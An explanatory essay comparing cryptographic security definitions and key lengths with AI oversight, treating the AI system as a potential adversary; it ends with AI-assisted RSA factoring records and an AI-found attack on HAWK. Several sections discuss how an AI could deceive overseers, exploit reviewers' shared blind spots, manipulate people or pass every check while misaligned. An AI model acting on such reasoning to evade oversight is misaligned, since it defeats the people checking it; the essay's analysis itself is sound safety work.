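# Why polynomial-time bounds and security parameters fail against growing AI capability

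## How cryptography limits what an attacker can do

Cryptography is the study of methods for keeping information secret and authentic. Cryptographers prove these methods secure against attackers with limited computing power, and they lengthen keys to stay ahead of faster computers. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, the possible attacker is the AI system itself, which its developers are deliberately making more capable. Which parts of the cryptographic approach still work in that case, and can a limit defined relative to whoever checks the system's work replace a fixed one?

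### A cipher that needs no limit on the attacker

Some ciphers are secure no matter how much computing power an attacker has, a property cryptographers call information-theoretic security. One example is the one-time pad, which takes a message written in 0s and 1s and adds a random key of the same length, bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. If the message is 1011 and the key is 0110, the ciphertext (the scrambled text that an eavesdropper can see) is 1101. The receiver adds the key again and gets 1011 back. An eavesdropper who tries all 16 possible keys on 1101 gets all 16 four-bit messages, each exactly once, and has no reason to prefer any of them, so a faster computer wouldn't help.

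Perfect secrecy requires a key that is as long as the message and used only once. As Nautilus' *The Cost of Cryptography* points out, streaming a film this way would require both ends to have a film-length key. Short, reusable keys become possible if we assume the attacker can do only a limited number of computations in a given time, and accept that the attacker has a tiny chance of success. Under this weaker guarantee, called computational security, an attack exists and anyone with enough time could run it.

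The mathematician John Nash (1955) explained the idea to the US National Security Agency (NSA) long before it became standard, in letters transcribed as *John Nash on cryptography*. He observed that about r bits of ciphertext are enough, in principle, to determine an r-bit key. But finding the key may take too much computation for anyone to finish, and the user can make a search through all 2^r keys impractical by choosing a large enough r.

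### Trying every key

A 4-bit key has 16 possible values, so an attacker who can recognise the right one needs at most 16 attempts. A fifth bit raises the maximum to 32. In general, a k-bit key takes up to 2^k attempts, and about half that on average, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. For the user, each extra bit adds one coin flip when making the key and one bit of storage.

Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) estimated in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that a programmable chip, costing about $400 with its card, could test 30 million keys a second. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and an attacker has to test half of them on average, which would take the chip about five hours. The 56-bit keys of DES, then the US government's encryption standard, have 16 more bits, which makes the search 65,536 times as long,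 or about 38 years. For a 128-bit key, the same chip would need more than 10^23 years.

An attacker with more money can search faster by splitting the keys among more chips. Blaze and colleagues calculated that $10 million of custom chips would find a DES key in six minutes on average. That is about three million times faster than the single chip, but adding 22 bits to the key would offset the speedup.

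### The security game

Counting keys deals with only one attack, but a security claim has to cover attacks nobody has thought of yet, so cryptographers state it as a game. The game is between a challenger, who runs the scheme honestly, and an adversary, which is whoever or whatever the claim must hold against. For encryption, the adversary picks two messages of equal length, the challenger encrypts one of them under a fresh random key, and the adversary has to tell which one was encrypted.

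Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, define such games as two experiments that differ only in what the challenger does. The challenger encrypts the first message in Experiment 0 and the second message in Experiment 1. The adversary's advantage is how much its probability of answering "1" differs between the two experiments. An adversary who guesses blindly has advantage 0, and one who is always right has advantage 1. The rules specify what the adversary may see and what counts as winning, but not what method it must use.

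*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) presents a security game for language models and the agents that run on them. It defines security as protection from malicious actors other than the model itself, which leaves out the case where the model is the adversary.

An adversary with unlimited time can win the encryption game against short keys by searching, so the definition of security must limit the adversary's running time. The usual limit is probabilistic polynomial time, which means that the adversary may make random choices and that, for some constant c, its running time on inputs of length n grows no faster than n^c. Here n is the security parameter, a number the user can raise, such as the key length. In *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations*, Rosulek compares it to a knob for tuning security to any desired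 level. He also gives the main reason for choosing polynomials, which is that repeating a polynomial-time process a polynomial number of times still takes polynomial time, so an attacker who combines or reruns efficient attacks this way still counts as efficient.

Cryptography models an attacker as an algorithm. The course handout *Formal Models for Cryptography* questions this, since people break codes with judgment and intuition, but defends it on practical grounds because modern systems are so complex that attackers have to automate their attacks anyway. The objection mostly doesn't apply when the attacker is an AI system, which is already a program.

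The definition must also limit the attacker's chance of success. No scheme can prevent an attacker from guessing an n-bit key at random, which succeeds with probability 1/2^n. The definition therefore allows any probability that is negligible, meaning eventually smaller than one over any polynomial in n, as 1/2^n is. A probability of 1/n^5 is too large, because an attacker who makes n^5 independent tries, which is still a polynomial number, will probably succeed at least once. If the probability for each try is negligible, the chance of succeeding even once stays negligible over any polynomial number of tries.

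Put together, a scheme is secure if every probabilistic polynomial-time adversary has only a negligible advantage in the game.

### Proof by reduction

Nobody has proved outright that a cipher with short reusable keys meets this definition. Such a proof would also settle an open question by showing that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Cryptographers instead assume that some problem has no fast solution (a hardness assumption) and show that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve that problem.

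A small case shows the mechanics. Take a generator, a program that stretches a short random key into a long string, and assume that no efficient program can tell its strings from truly random ones. Encrypt a message by adding the generator's string to it, as in the one-time pad. Now suppose that some adversary A wins the encryption game with probability 1/2 + a. From A one can build a solver B for the generator problem:

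1. B receives a long string and has to decide whether it came from the generator or from pure chance.
2. B plays the challenger for A. It takes A's two messages, picks one at random, adds the string to it and hands over the result.
3. If A names the right message, B answers "generator". Otherwise B answers "random".

If the string is truly random, the encryption is a one-time pad, and A is right with probability exactly 1/2. If the string came from the generator, A is right with probability 1/2 + a. So B tells the two cases apart with advantage a, which must be negligible if the assumption is true.

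Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, gives the general form of a security reduction. For every adversary A against the scheme there is a solver B for the hard problem, with p_A ≤ p_B + ε and t_B ≤ t_A + δ, where p is the probability of winning and t is the running time. When ε and δ are very small, the reduction is tight, and breaking the scheme is about as hard as solving the problem. Many reductions are looser. If a proof gives only p_A ≤ 2^30 × p_B, and the problem takes 2^128 operations to solve, the proof guarantees only that breaking the scheme takes at least 2^98 operations.

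A reduction moves the doubt about a scheme to an assumption but doesn't remove it. Nash's case shows why that doubt matters. He conjectured that for almost all sufficiently complex ciphers, the work of finding the key grows exponentially with its length. He said he did not expect a proof, and he offered the NSA a machine that he believed had this property. The NSA (1955) turned it down, and an internal memo judged that its principle "affords only limited security". The computer scientist David S. Johnson, quoted by the editor of Nash's letters, reports that researchers found the scheme easy to break once the letters became public in 2012. The machine's enormous number of keys did not protect it, because an attacker could break it without trying them all.

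### Asymptotic and concrete security

The definition above is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as n grows without limit. *Introduction to Cryptology* (Pintore, 2020) also gives the concrete version, under which a scheme is secure if any adversary running for time at most t succeeds with probability at most ε. A concrete claim states actual numbers for t and ε at one fixed size.

The two can disagree badly. An attack that takes n^100 steps runs in polynomial time, so it counts as efficient, and a scheme that falls to it is asymptotically broken. An attack that takes 2^(n/1000) steps is exponential and the definition ignores it. Here is what the two cost at some real key sizes (128 bits is common for ciphers, while 3,072 and 15,360 bits are sizes for RSA, a public-key system based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers) and at one size far beyond them:

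| n | n^100 steps | 2^(n/1000) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2^700 | about 1.1 |
| 3,072 | about 2^1,158 | about 8 |
| 15,360 | about 2^1,391 | about 42,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 2^2,152 | 2^3,000 |

The exponential attack is faster until n reaches about 2.1 million. At every size anyone uses, the "inefficient" attack would finish instantly, while the "efficient" one could never finish. Rosulek concedes the point with an even larger exponent, n^1000, but keeps polynomial time because it is convenient in proofs. The convention has served well because the polynomial-time algorithms people have found so far tend to have small exponents, but the definition does not guarantee this.

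Introductions to cryptography often move from asymptotic definitions of security to claims about security in practice without distinguishing the two. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, first defines a scheme as secure if efficient adversaries have only a negligible chance of success. It then says that in practice a secure scheme will stay unbroken for hundreds or thousands of years with foreseeable technology. This does not follow from the definition, because it also requires a particular key length and an estimate of the best attack at that length.

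Bits of security are the usual unit for such estimates. A scheme has k bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^k operations. A more careful definition, which *A Time-Success Ratio Analysis of wPRF-based Leakage-Resilient Stream Ciphers* (2015) credits to the cryptographer Michael Luby, also covers attacks that stop early and may succeed by chance. It requires that any adversary running for s steps succeed with probability below s/2^k. Against a scheme with 128 bits of security, an adversary running for 2^80 steps has less than a one in 2^48 chance of success.

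The number measures how much work an attack takes, so it can be well below the length of the key or output. SHA-1 is a hash function, a program that condenses any file into a short fingerprint, here of 160 bits. Finding two files with the same fingerprint should take about 2^80 evaluations, because any matching pair among the files tried counts. In 2017 researchers found a pair with work equivalent to about 2^63 evaluations, and Rosulek cites an estimate of $560,000 for that much computing at normal cloud prices. His own figures, at 2018 prices, are about $130 million for 2^75 processor cycles and about $20 trillion for 2^92, roughly the GDP of the United States. Special-purpose hardware would lower those costs, but not enough for anyone to afford 2^128.

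Even as a measure of strength, the single number is now in doubt. *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that earlier editions defined strength as 2^s operations "of some kind", but that better attacks and the prospect of quantum computers have put this definition in question. For newer algorithms, the draft uses categories defined by a reference task. Category 1, for example, means at least as hard to break as searching for a 128-bit key of AES, today's standard cipher.

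### What keeps the defender ahead

All of this works in practice because the defender can raise a parameter, such as key length, with little extra computing. Blaze and colleagues noted that encrypting with 128-bit keys typically takes little more computing than with 40-bit keys, and concluded that there was rarely any reason to give less sensitive data weaker protection.

The attacker's work also grows much faster than the user's as the key gets longer. If every computer became a thousand times faster, ten more bits of key would cancel the attacker's gain, and users wouldn't notice the extra work because their own computers would be faster too. General progress in hardware therefore favours the defender against exponential attacks. If the best attack took only n^3 steps, where n is the key length, the key would have to be ten times as long to cancel the same gain.

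Finally, choosing a key length requires predicting what attackers will be able to do, because some data must stay secret for decades. Blaze and colleagues thought that 75 bits were enough in 1996 and wanted protection for 20 years. They assumed that the computing power available for a given sum doubles every 18 months. That gives a little over 13 doublings in 20 years, so they added about 14 bits and recommended at least 90. Their forecast covers only hardware and assumes that nobody finds a shortcut. They admitted that cryptographers regard this as "a rash assumption", and many of their colleagues would have doubled the key length to be safe. NIST qualifies its own projections in the same way, warning that a newly discovered weakness or an unexpected jump in processing power can end an algorithm's security lifetime early.

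## What changes when developers strengthen the potential adversary

Blaze and colleagues added 14 bits to their recommended key length to allow for progress that other people would make. AI developers, by contrast, themselves build the system that might one day deceive its overseer (the person, model or combination of them that checks its work), and they spend heavily to make it more capable. The system may well turn out to be honest, but a security claim has to hold even if it isn't.

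### Polynomial time excludes no AI

Today's chatbots are programs that run in polynomial time. A standard language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The computation for each token grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text so far, so a text of n tokens takes at most on the order of n² steps. A larger model multiplies that count by a larger constant. A developer could tell an AI to run an exponential search, but the AI would finish it only on small inputs. In practice, the class of polynomial-time adversaries contains every AI anyone can build, weak or strong.

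A guarantee against the whole class of polynomial-time adversaries would be valuable because it would hold however capable the AI became, but it is hard to get. In the encryption game, the limit on running time is useful because it rules out trying every key, an attack the user can make exponentially long. The same limit would help an overseer only if deceiving the overseer took more than polynomial time, and nobody has shown that it does.

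It isn't clear how to state such a result. Suppose an engineer reviews code changes of up to 10,000 characters. If the engineer would approve any harmful change, that change is a fixed string, and a program that contains the string can print it in about 10,000 steps. Asymptotic definitions don't help here because nothing in the example grows, so there is no n in which the running time could be polynomial or the chance of success negligible.

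Cryptographers face the same problem with any single hash function. Two files with the same hash always exist, so a program that prints them exists too, and the function is safe only as long as nobody knows such a program. The engineer likewise relies on the AI being unable to work out the string, which becomes less certain as the developer makes the AI more capable.

### No known equivalent of key length

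The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2009) reports in the post *The Doghouse* that AES runs about 40% slower with a 256-bit key than with a 128-bit key. The longer key multiplies the number of keys an attacker must search by 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

An overseer can raise the number of reviewers, the hours they spend or the number of tests they run. Suppose that each reviewer misses a bad answer half the time. If their mistakes were independent, ten reviewers would all miss it with probability 1/1,024, and each extra reviewer would halve that again, so the number of reviewers would be a true security parameter. But an adversary can choose answers that exploit what the reviewers have in common. If they all share a blind spot, adding more of them does nothing to stop an AI that has found it.

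Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has looked for a procedure that would multiply the difficulty of finding an input that makes a system behave badly. Repeating the procedure would raise that difficulty exponentially. He later acknowledged that his candidate procedure can't work on its own.

Even a security parameter with exponential returns protects only against attacks that cannot bypass it. *AI safety mindset*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes a program that guards a dangerous action with a random 20-character password. Its builder has proved that it only ever replies "Yep" or "Nope". With 95 printable characters, there are about 3.6 × 10^39 possible passwords. But the program compares the characters in order and stops at the first wrong one, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. By timing the replies, an attacker can find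 the password one character at a time, in at most 20 × 95 = 1,900 guesses plus repeats to average out noise. Doubling the password's length to 40 characters would square the number of possibilities but only double the number of guesses the attacker needs.

Arbital extends the point to human brains, which it describes as complicated, poorly understood systems "with no security guarantees". It argues that an AI far beyond human ability is extremely likely to be able to manipulate anyone it can show information to. The argument is an analogy with computer security, so it doesn't establish how capable an AI would have to be to do this.

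### Both sides improve together

Progress in AI, like progress in computer hardware, helps both sides. A better training method gives the developer a better model to use as an overseer, but it also improves the system under review, which is trained with the same method.

Whether the overseer keeps up depends on how much of the checking AI can do, since the people involved do not improve at the same rate as the AI. It also depends on whether the AI assistants are honest. If they are copies of the system being checked, the overseer is relying on the honesty it was supposed to check.

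### An illustration with made-up rates

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker can do 2^80 operations today and that this number grows tenfold a year. Ten is about 2^3.3, so the attacker gains 3.3 bits a year. A 128-bit key is 48 bits out of reach, so the attacker will be able to try every key after about 14 years (48/3.3). A 256-bit key is 176 bits out of reach and lasts about 53 years.

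For oversight, we can also measure the abilities of the model and the overseer in doublings, and assume that the gap between them determines the probability that oversight fails. In this example, the odds of a deception getting through are 1 to 1,024 today and double each time the model gains one doubling on the overseer. If the model gains r doublings a year and the overseer gains a fraction s of that, the gap widens by (1 − s) × r doublings a year. The odds become even once the gap has widened by ten doublings. The last column of the table assumes s = 1/2.

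| Growth in ability per year | 128-bit key lasts | 256-bit key lasts | Oversight fails half the time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 48 years | 176 years | 20 years |
| 10 times | 14 years | 53 years | 6 years |
| 100 times | 7 years | 26 years | 3 years |
| 1,000 times | 5 years | 18 years | 2 years |

Faster progress shortens all three periods. The user of the cipher can easily compensate by lengthening the key, but the overseer has no equivalent parameter to increase. Going from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key more than triples the key's life at any of these rates and takes 40% more computing.

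In this model, the overseer can increase s. With tenfold growth and s at 0.9, oversight takes 30 years to reach a 50% chance of failure. With s at 1, the gap between the overseer and the model never widens, however fast progress is. So faster progress weakens oversight only if the overseer gains less from it than the model does. Experiments with pairs of unequal models have begun to measure how much the gap matters.

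### What no AI can do

Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, points out that if P ≠ NP, the resulting limits apply to every possible reasoner. In scheduling, planning and simulation, the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A superintelligence might have better rules of thumb for searching them, but it could not change the problem's complexity class. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* argues that fears about AI rest on intuitions about "intelligence", which has no technical definition, whereas computational hardness does.

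Physics also limits the attacker's growth. Schneier's 1996 calculation, repeated in *The Doghouse*, starts from the least energy an ideal computer needs to change one bit, which is proportional to its temperature. At 3.2 degrees above absolute zero, his figure for the temperature of space, this is 4.4 × 10^-16 ergs. The sun puts out about 1.21 × 10^41 ergs a year, enough for 2.7 × 10^56 bit changes, which would take a counter to about 2^187. A supernova would take it to 2^219. By the same arithmetic, counting to 2^256 would take about a hundred billion supernovas, and testing the keys would take still more energy. The attacker in the illustration would need the sun's entire output after about 32 years, so it could not sustain its tenfold growth for the 53 years that the 256-bit key is supposed to last.

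The energy argument does not cover reversible computing. In a post to a cryptography mailing list, *septillion operations per second*, Goldberg (2001) objected that the energy goes into erasing bits, which reversible computing avoids. Even if they used no energy, 10^20 processors each testing 10^20 keys a second would need about 4 × 10^29 years to try 2^256 keys.

A quantum computer could find the key faster using Grover's algorithm, which effectively halves the key length, as Schneier explains in *Cryptography after the Aliens Land* (2018). A 256-bit key would then be as strong as a 128-bit key is against an ordinary computer. The search would still take about 2^128 steps, or about 10^22 years on a single machine doing a billion steps a second.

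The objection is correct about brute force, and developers can use that. If an action requires a random 256-bit key that the AI does not have, no amount of intelligence will let it guess the key.

An energy limit on counting doesn't apply to an attack that avoids counting, and Schneier himself says that cryptanalysis is the search for shortcuts. Hardness results are also narrow in scope. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* explains that they mainly concern methods that solve every case of a problem, and how those methods behave as the cases grow. A delivery company needs a good route through this week's addresses, and it can get one without a method that finds the best route through any set of addresses. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that arguments from hardness ignore constant factors and the option of using more resources, and that a small advantage in intelligence can bring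 a large advantage in results.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system could do anything, but the argument about oversight doesn't depend on that claim. It depends only on two others, both still true. Nobody has shown that deceiving an overseer is impossible for such a system, and nobody has an easy way to make it impossible.

Complexity also limits the overseer, whose job may be harder because hiding a flaw in a long program can be much easier than finding it. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that external filters that use much less compute than the model are not always enough.

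### Assuming no limit at all

Cryptography limits the adversary with an absolute bound, such as "fewer than 2^128 operations", that does not depend on the defender. One alternative is to drop the bound. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what an AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the result would be a disaster, he considers the design faulty, even if the AI will never have such power. He compares such a design to a rocket whose engines would explode if four planets lined up. NASA would fix that flaw even if the planets were not due to line up for a hundred years.

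The *omni test* changes how developers design safeguards. Suppose programmers plan to watch an AI for unexpected gains in ability and press a pause button if they see one. This works only if the gain is slow enough for them to react. The test favours an AI that detects the gain itself and pauses until someone approves it, so the speed of the gain no longer matters. Physical barriers, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, remain useful as a second line of defence.

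An Arbital article reaches the same conclusion from computer security. It adapts a remark of Schneier's to distinguish security against a little brother, against major governments and against superintelligences. It argues that people can't obtain security against a superintelligence, or know that they have it. The first line of defence should therefore be an AI that doesn't want to cause harm.

This resembles the one-time pad, which is also secure against an unlimited adversary, but the one-time pad has a proof that anyone can check. Developers can't make an AI omnipotent to test it, so they would have to establish the result by understanding the AI's design, and current methods don't allow that for large models.

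In an unsigned comment under the Arbital article, a critic argues for postponing such caution. The critic accepts that designers should expect a system to pursue its stated goal very effectively, but finds it much more speculative to assume that any impressive training run may produce a malicious superintelligence. Some approaches to controlling AI would make systems a hundred times as expensive to run, and the critic would rather fix problems like that first and turn to the security mindset once workable approaches exist.

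*Extreme Security*, another forum post, goes further and argues that designing for every possible adversary misstates the threat. Its first example is the password "password", which is a bad choice because attackers are likely to try it. If some quirk guaranteed that they never would, it would be an excellent choice. In this view, security means stopping the opponents one will actually face. But in discussions of AI, when someone suggests an oversight method, someone else imagines an AI with exactly the mind needed to defeat it. Developers choose how to train their systems, and the training may make such a mind very unlikely. Anyone who claims that a method will fail, and not merely that it is risky, should therefore explain how the training would produce that mind.

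The post concedes that this reasoning is fragile, because it depends on how and when people build advanced AI. A commenter replies that training works like a filter that passes both aligned systems and those that happen to fool every check. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of a million possible systems are aligned and 100 of the others would fool every check. The checks would catch 99.99% of the bad systems, yet 100 of the 110 that pass would be bad. If 10,000 of the million were aligned instead, about 99% of those that pass would be good. The dispute is about these proportions, which neither the post nor the reply estimates.

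### Requiring the overseer to know what the model knows

Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, uses a relative bound, which limits the gap or ratio between the adversary's capability and the defender's. A person first oversees a weak AI, then uses copies of it as assistants to oversee a slightly stronger one, and repeats the process. This is meant to keep the person and the assistants together always ahead of the system in training.

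To say what "ahead" means, Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, defines when one set of beliefs dominates another from the point of view of an observer. Write E for the observer's expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for the model's. The overseer's beliefs dominate the model's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

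E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

If the overseer dominates the model, the observer's best estimate of X is the estimate the observer expects the overseer to have, whatever the observer learns about the beliefs of either. Let X be 1 if a piece of code contains a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the observer learns that the overseer's probability of a backdoor is 5% and the model's is 90%. If the overseer dominates, the observer stays at 5%, trusting that the overseer has already taken account of everything the model knows. If learning the model's probability would move the observer towards 90%, the overseer does not dominate.

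A model might not reveal what it believes, so the full definition doesn't rely on asking it. One can also infer its beliefs from what it is trying to achieve, as one infers from a chess program's move which line of play it expects to win. The overseer epistemically dominates the model if the overseer's stated beliefs dominate those that any reasonable method would ascribe to the model. An overseer that meets this standard knows about any working backdoor in a computer design the model proposes.

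Christiano notes that no fixed overseer can dominate every computation, since some computations have arbitrarily sophisticated beliefs. The overseer therefore has to grow with the system, ideally staying only slightly more powerful. A comment under the post, apparently also his, proposes that an overseeing process with a budget of kn should dominate a similar process with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. If k is 2, a model with a budget of 1,000 units needs an overseer with 2,000. If the model's budget grows tenfold, the overseer's must also grow tenfold, to 20,000. A cipher's user could offset the same growth in an attacker's budget by adding about 3.3 bits to the key. Christiano's target would keep the overseer from falling behind, but it wouldn't provide the large margin that a longer key gives for little extra computation.

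Christiano calls the definition preliminary. It doesn't settle which ways of ascribing beliefs are reasonable, and it depends on the observer. A debate that Alice judges can't meet the standard from Bob's point of view unless Bob believes Alice knows everything he knows. Meeting the definition also guarantees only that the observer doesn't expect the model to trick the overseer, and the model might still get lucky. Christiano thinks none of the practical methods he lists would plausibly meet the definition without further ideas. He worries most about models whose reasoning works well in practice but can't be explained, because the overseer would have to learn what their internal calculations mean.

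### Measuring a fixed limit

Regulators and AI companies take a third approach when they set thresholds for training compute or test whether a model has particular dangerous capabilities. They still use an absolute bound, but try to find it by measurement. In the *omni test* article, Yudkowsky considers it reasonable to estimate an AI's actual abilities and build fallback precautions around the estimate. But he doubts that anyone could become extremely confident of an upper limit on what an advanced AI can do, so he would not let the AI's safety depend on one.

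Such a measurement also applies only to one system at one time. If an attacker's computers become ten times as fast, the user of a 128-bit key can calculate how much security margin is lost. A developer who trains a more capable model has no comparable formula for predicting what it will be able to do, so the developer has to run the tests again.

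## RSA and HAWK: key sizes against better attacks

In 2026, AI models helped people run an old attack on RSA much faster, and one of them found a better attack on HAWK, a newer scheme for digital signatures. A longer key can make up for either advance, but the HAWK attack requires a much larger increase in key length.

### Why factoring breaks RSA

An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes. In a toy version the primes are 17 and 97, so N is 1,649. The public key also contains an exponent, here 5. To encrypt the number 7, the sender computes 7^5 = 16,807 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 1,649, which is 317. The owner of the key raises 317 to the power 1,229, takes the remainder again and gets 7 back.

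The exponent 1,229 is the private key. It works because 5 × 1,229 = 6,145 is one more than a multiple of 1,536, which is 16 × 96, the product of the two primes after subtracting one from each. An attacker who factors N = 1,649 into 17 × 97 can compute 1,536 and then easily find the private key.

The fastest published method for factoring a large N is the number field sieve. Like several simpler methods, it looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N. For 1,649, the simplest version starts with 41² = 1,681 and 43² = 1,849, which leave remainders of 32 and 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product, 6,400, is 80². Since 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. So 1,649 divides 114² − 80², which is 34 × 194. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, one of the secret primes.

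At real sizes, most remainders have large prime factors and are useless. The attacker has to sift through an enormous number of candidates for those that split into small primes, and then solve a huge system of linear equations to find a combination whose product is a square. The estimated running time is

exp((64/9)^(1/3) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and exp is its inverse. An attack that took exponential time would have ln N itself in the exponent, since ln N is proportional to the key length. The number field sieve has little more than its cube root, so its running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

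*Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring records, uses this formula to estimate the work at 896 and 2,048 bits. Applying it to the other sizes gives:

| Length of N in bits | Estimated steps | Work compared with 829 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | 2^79.1 | 1 |
| 862 | 2^80.5 | 2.6 times |
| 896 | 2^81.9 | 6.7 times |
| 1,024 | 2^86.8 | 200 times |
| 2,048 | 2^116.9 | 230 billion times |

The formula leaves out lower-order terms, so its ratios are more reliable than its absolute numbers. NIST's official ratings are 5 to 13 bits lower: 80 bits of security for a 1,024-bit RSA key, 112 for 2,048 bits, 128 for 3,072, 192 for 7,680 and 256 for 15,360.

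These ratings show that key length is a less powerful security parameter for RSA than for a cipher such as AES. To go from 128 to 256 bits of security, an RSA key must become five times as long, while an AES key only has to double in length. With ordinary arithmetic, the time needed to use an RSA private key grows with the cube of its length, so using the longer key takes about 125 times as long. The attacker's work grows far more, by a factor of 2^128, but the user's work also grows by much more than the 40% that Schneier reported for AES.

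### Three records and one algorithm

The public factoring record stood at 829 bits from February 2020 until September 2026. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to factor an 896-bit number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists the two primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

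Both records used an existing algorithm, the number field sieve. *Is RSA broken?* attributes the gain to adapting existing sieve software to run on GPUs, the chips that also train AI models. AI coding agents did much of this work. Lu's factorization took about 13.5 GPU-years. Weis's took about 30, on up to 2,048 GPUs over ten days. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that those GPUs would otherwise have been idle.

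The reported GPU time fits this explanation. It was 2.2 times as much for the 896-bit number as for the 862-bit one, and the formula gives about 2.6 times as much work.

The engineering gain was still large. The 2020 record took about 2,700 years of computing on one processor core. The 896-bit number takes 6.7 times the work, so it would have taken about 18,000 core-years with the same software and hardware. Weis needed 30 GPU-years, so each GPU did the work of about 600 of the older cores.

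A user can offset an attacker's 600-fold gain by lengthening the key. A symmetric cipher key needs ten more bits. By the number field sieve formula, a 2,048-bit RSA key would need about 400 more bits, which would make private-key operations about 70% slower.

Users of 2,048-bit keys did not need to respond to these records. Scaling up from Weis's 30 GPU-years gives about 900 GPU-years for a 1,024-bit key, or a little over five months on the same 2,048 GPUs. A 2,048-bit key would take about 10^12 GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs.

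AI has also made some progress on the attack methods themselves. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that agents working with cryptographers reduced the resources needed to forge signatures with 1,024-bit keys and found a less resource-intensive way to factor such keys. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure against both attacks.

### The hidden symmetry in HAWK

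A large quantum computer could break RSA at any practical key length, so NIST has been selecting post-quantum replacements that should resist one. HAWK was a candidate for digital signatures, which let anyone with the public key check that a message came from the holder of the private key. In May 2026 NIST advanced HAWK to the third round of the competition.

HAWK uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A basis is a set of steps that can be combined to reach every point of the grid. In two dimensions, the steps (2, 1) and (1, 1) form a basis for all points with whole-number coordinates. Their squared lengths are 5 and 2, and their inner product, which measures the angle between them, is 3. A HAWK private key is a basis of this kind, and the public key gives the lengths and angles but not the directions. To forge signatures, an attacker must find any basis that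 fits the public key. A few guesses are enough in two dimensions, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, has 1,024 dimensions.

*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by the Anthropic researchers Straznickas and Weis, describes a shortcut found by Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than those Anthropic then sold to the public. The shortcut starts from the way HAWK makes its keys compact. The keys consist of polynomials in a quantity ζ, each with n coefficients, where n is 512 for HAWK-512. Replacing ζ by −ζ changes the sign of every odd power, so 3 + 5ζ + 2ζ² becomes 3 − 5ζ + 2ζ². This sign flip is a symmetry of the number system, because flipping two numbers and then adding or multiplying them gives the same result as adding or multiplying them first and then flipping.

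The attack uses the symmetry in three steps:

1. Write B for the private key and B′ for its flipped version. The attacker knows neither, but the matrix V that turns B into B′ must satisfy a set of linear equations, and the attacker can work out those equations from the public key.
2. The whole-number solutions of the equations form a new lattice with only n dimensions instead of 2n. V is one of its n + 2 shortest vectors, which the attacker can find with an existing algorithm.
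3. From V, the attacker calculates a basis that fits the public key and can sign in place of the original.

The second step takes most of the computation. It requires solving the shortest vector problem, which is to find the nonzero lattice point closest to the origin. By a common rule of thumb, this takes about 2^(0.292d) operations in d dimensions. HAWK-512's designers expected an attacker to face the problem in 452 dimensions, which would take about 2^132 operations, but the new attack needs only 257 dimensions, or about 2^75 operations.

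Most of the ingredients were already public. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had proved that an attacker who knew a suitable symmetry of the lattice could at least halve the number of security bits. They did not have such a symmetry, but Mythos Preview found one, and the third step uses their method. Two days after Anthropic published, Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) submitted *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*, which presents a weaker attack that needs 385 dimensions for HAWK-512.

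Anthropic reports that finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly helped the model organise its work. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work.

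### How much security HAWK lost

Straznickas and Weis estimate costs in gates, the elementary logic operations of a computer. Their table of costs covers a single solution of the shortest vector problem, and for the two full-size versions they also estimate the whole attack:

| Version | One solution, before and after | Whole attack, before | Whole attack, after (proved) | Whole attack, after (heuristic) |
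|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^74 → 2^52 | not given | not given | not given |
| HAWK-512 | 2^141 → 2^86 | 2^150 | at most 2^108 | about 2^81 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^278 → 2^158 | 2^288 | at most 2^182 | about 2^147 |

Anthropic's blog post gives different figures for HAWK-256, putting the expected work to recover a key at 2^64 before the attack and 2^38 after it. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the 2^38 matches the paper's estimate for a single solution under the rule of thumb, which is a different measure from gates. The paper's matching figure before the attack is 2^62, and 2^64 does not appear in its table.

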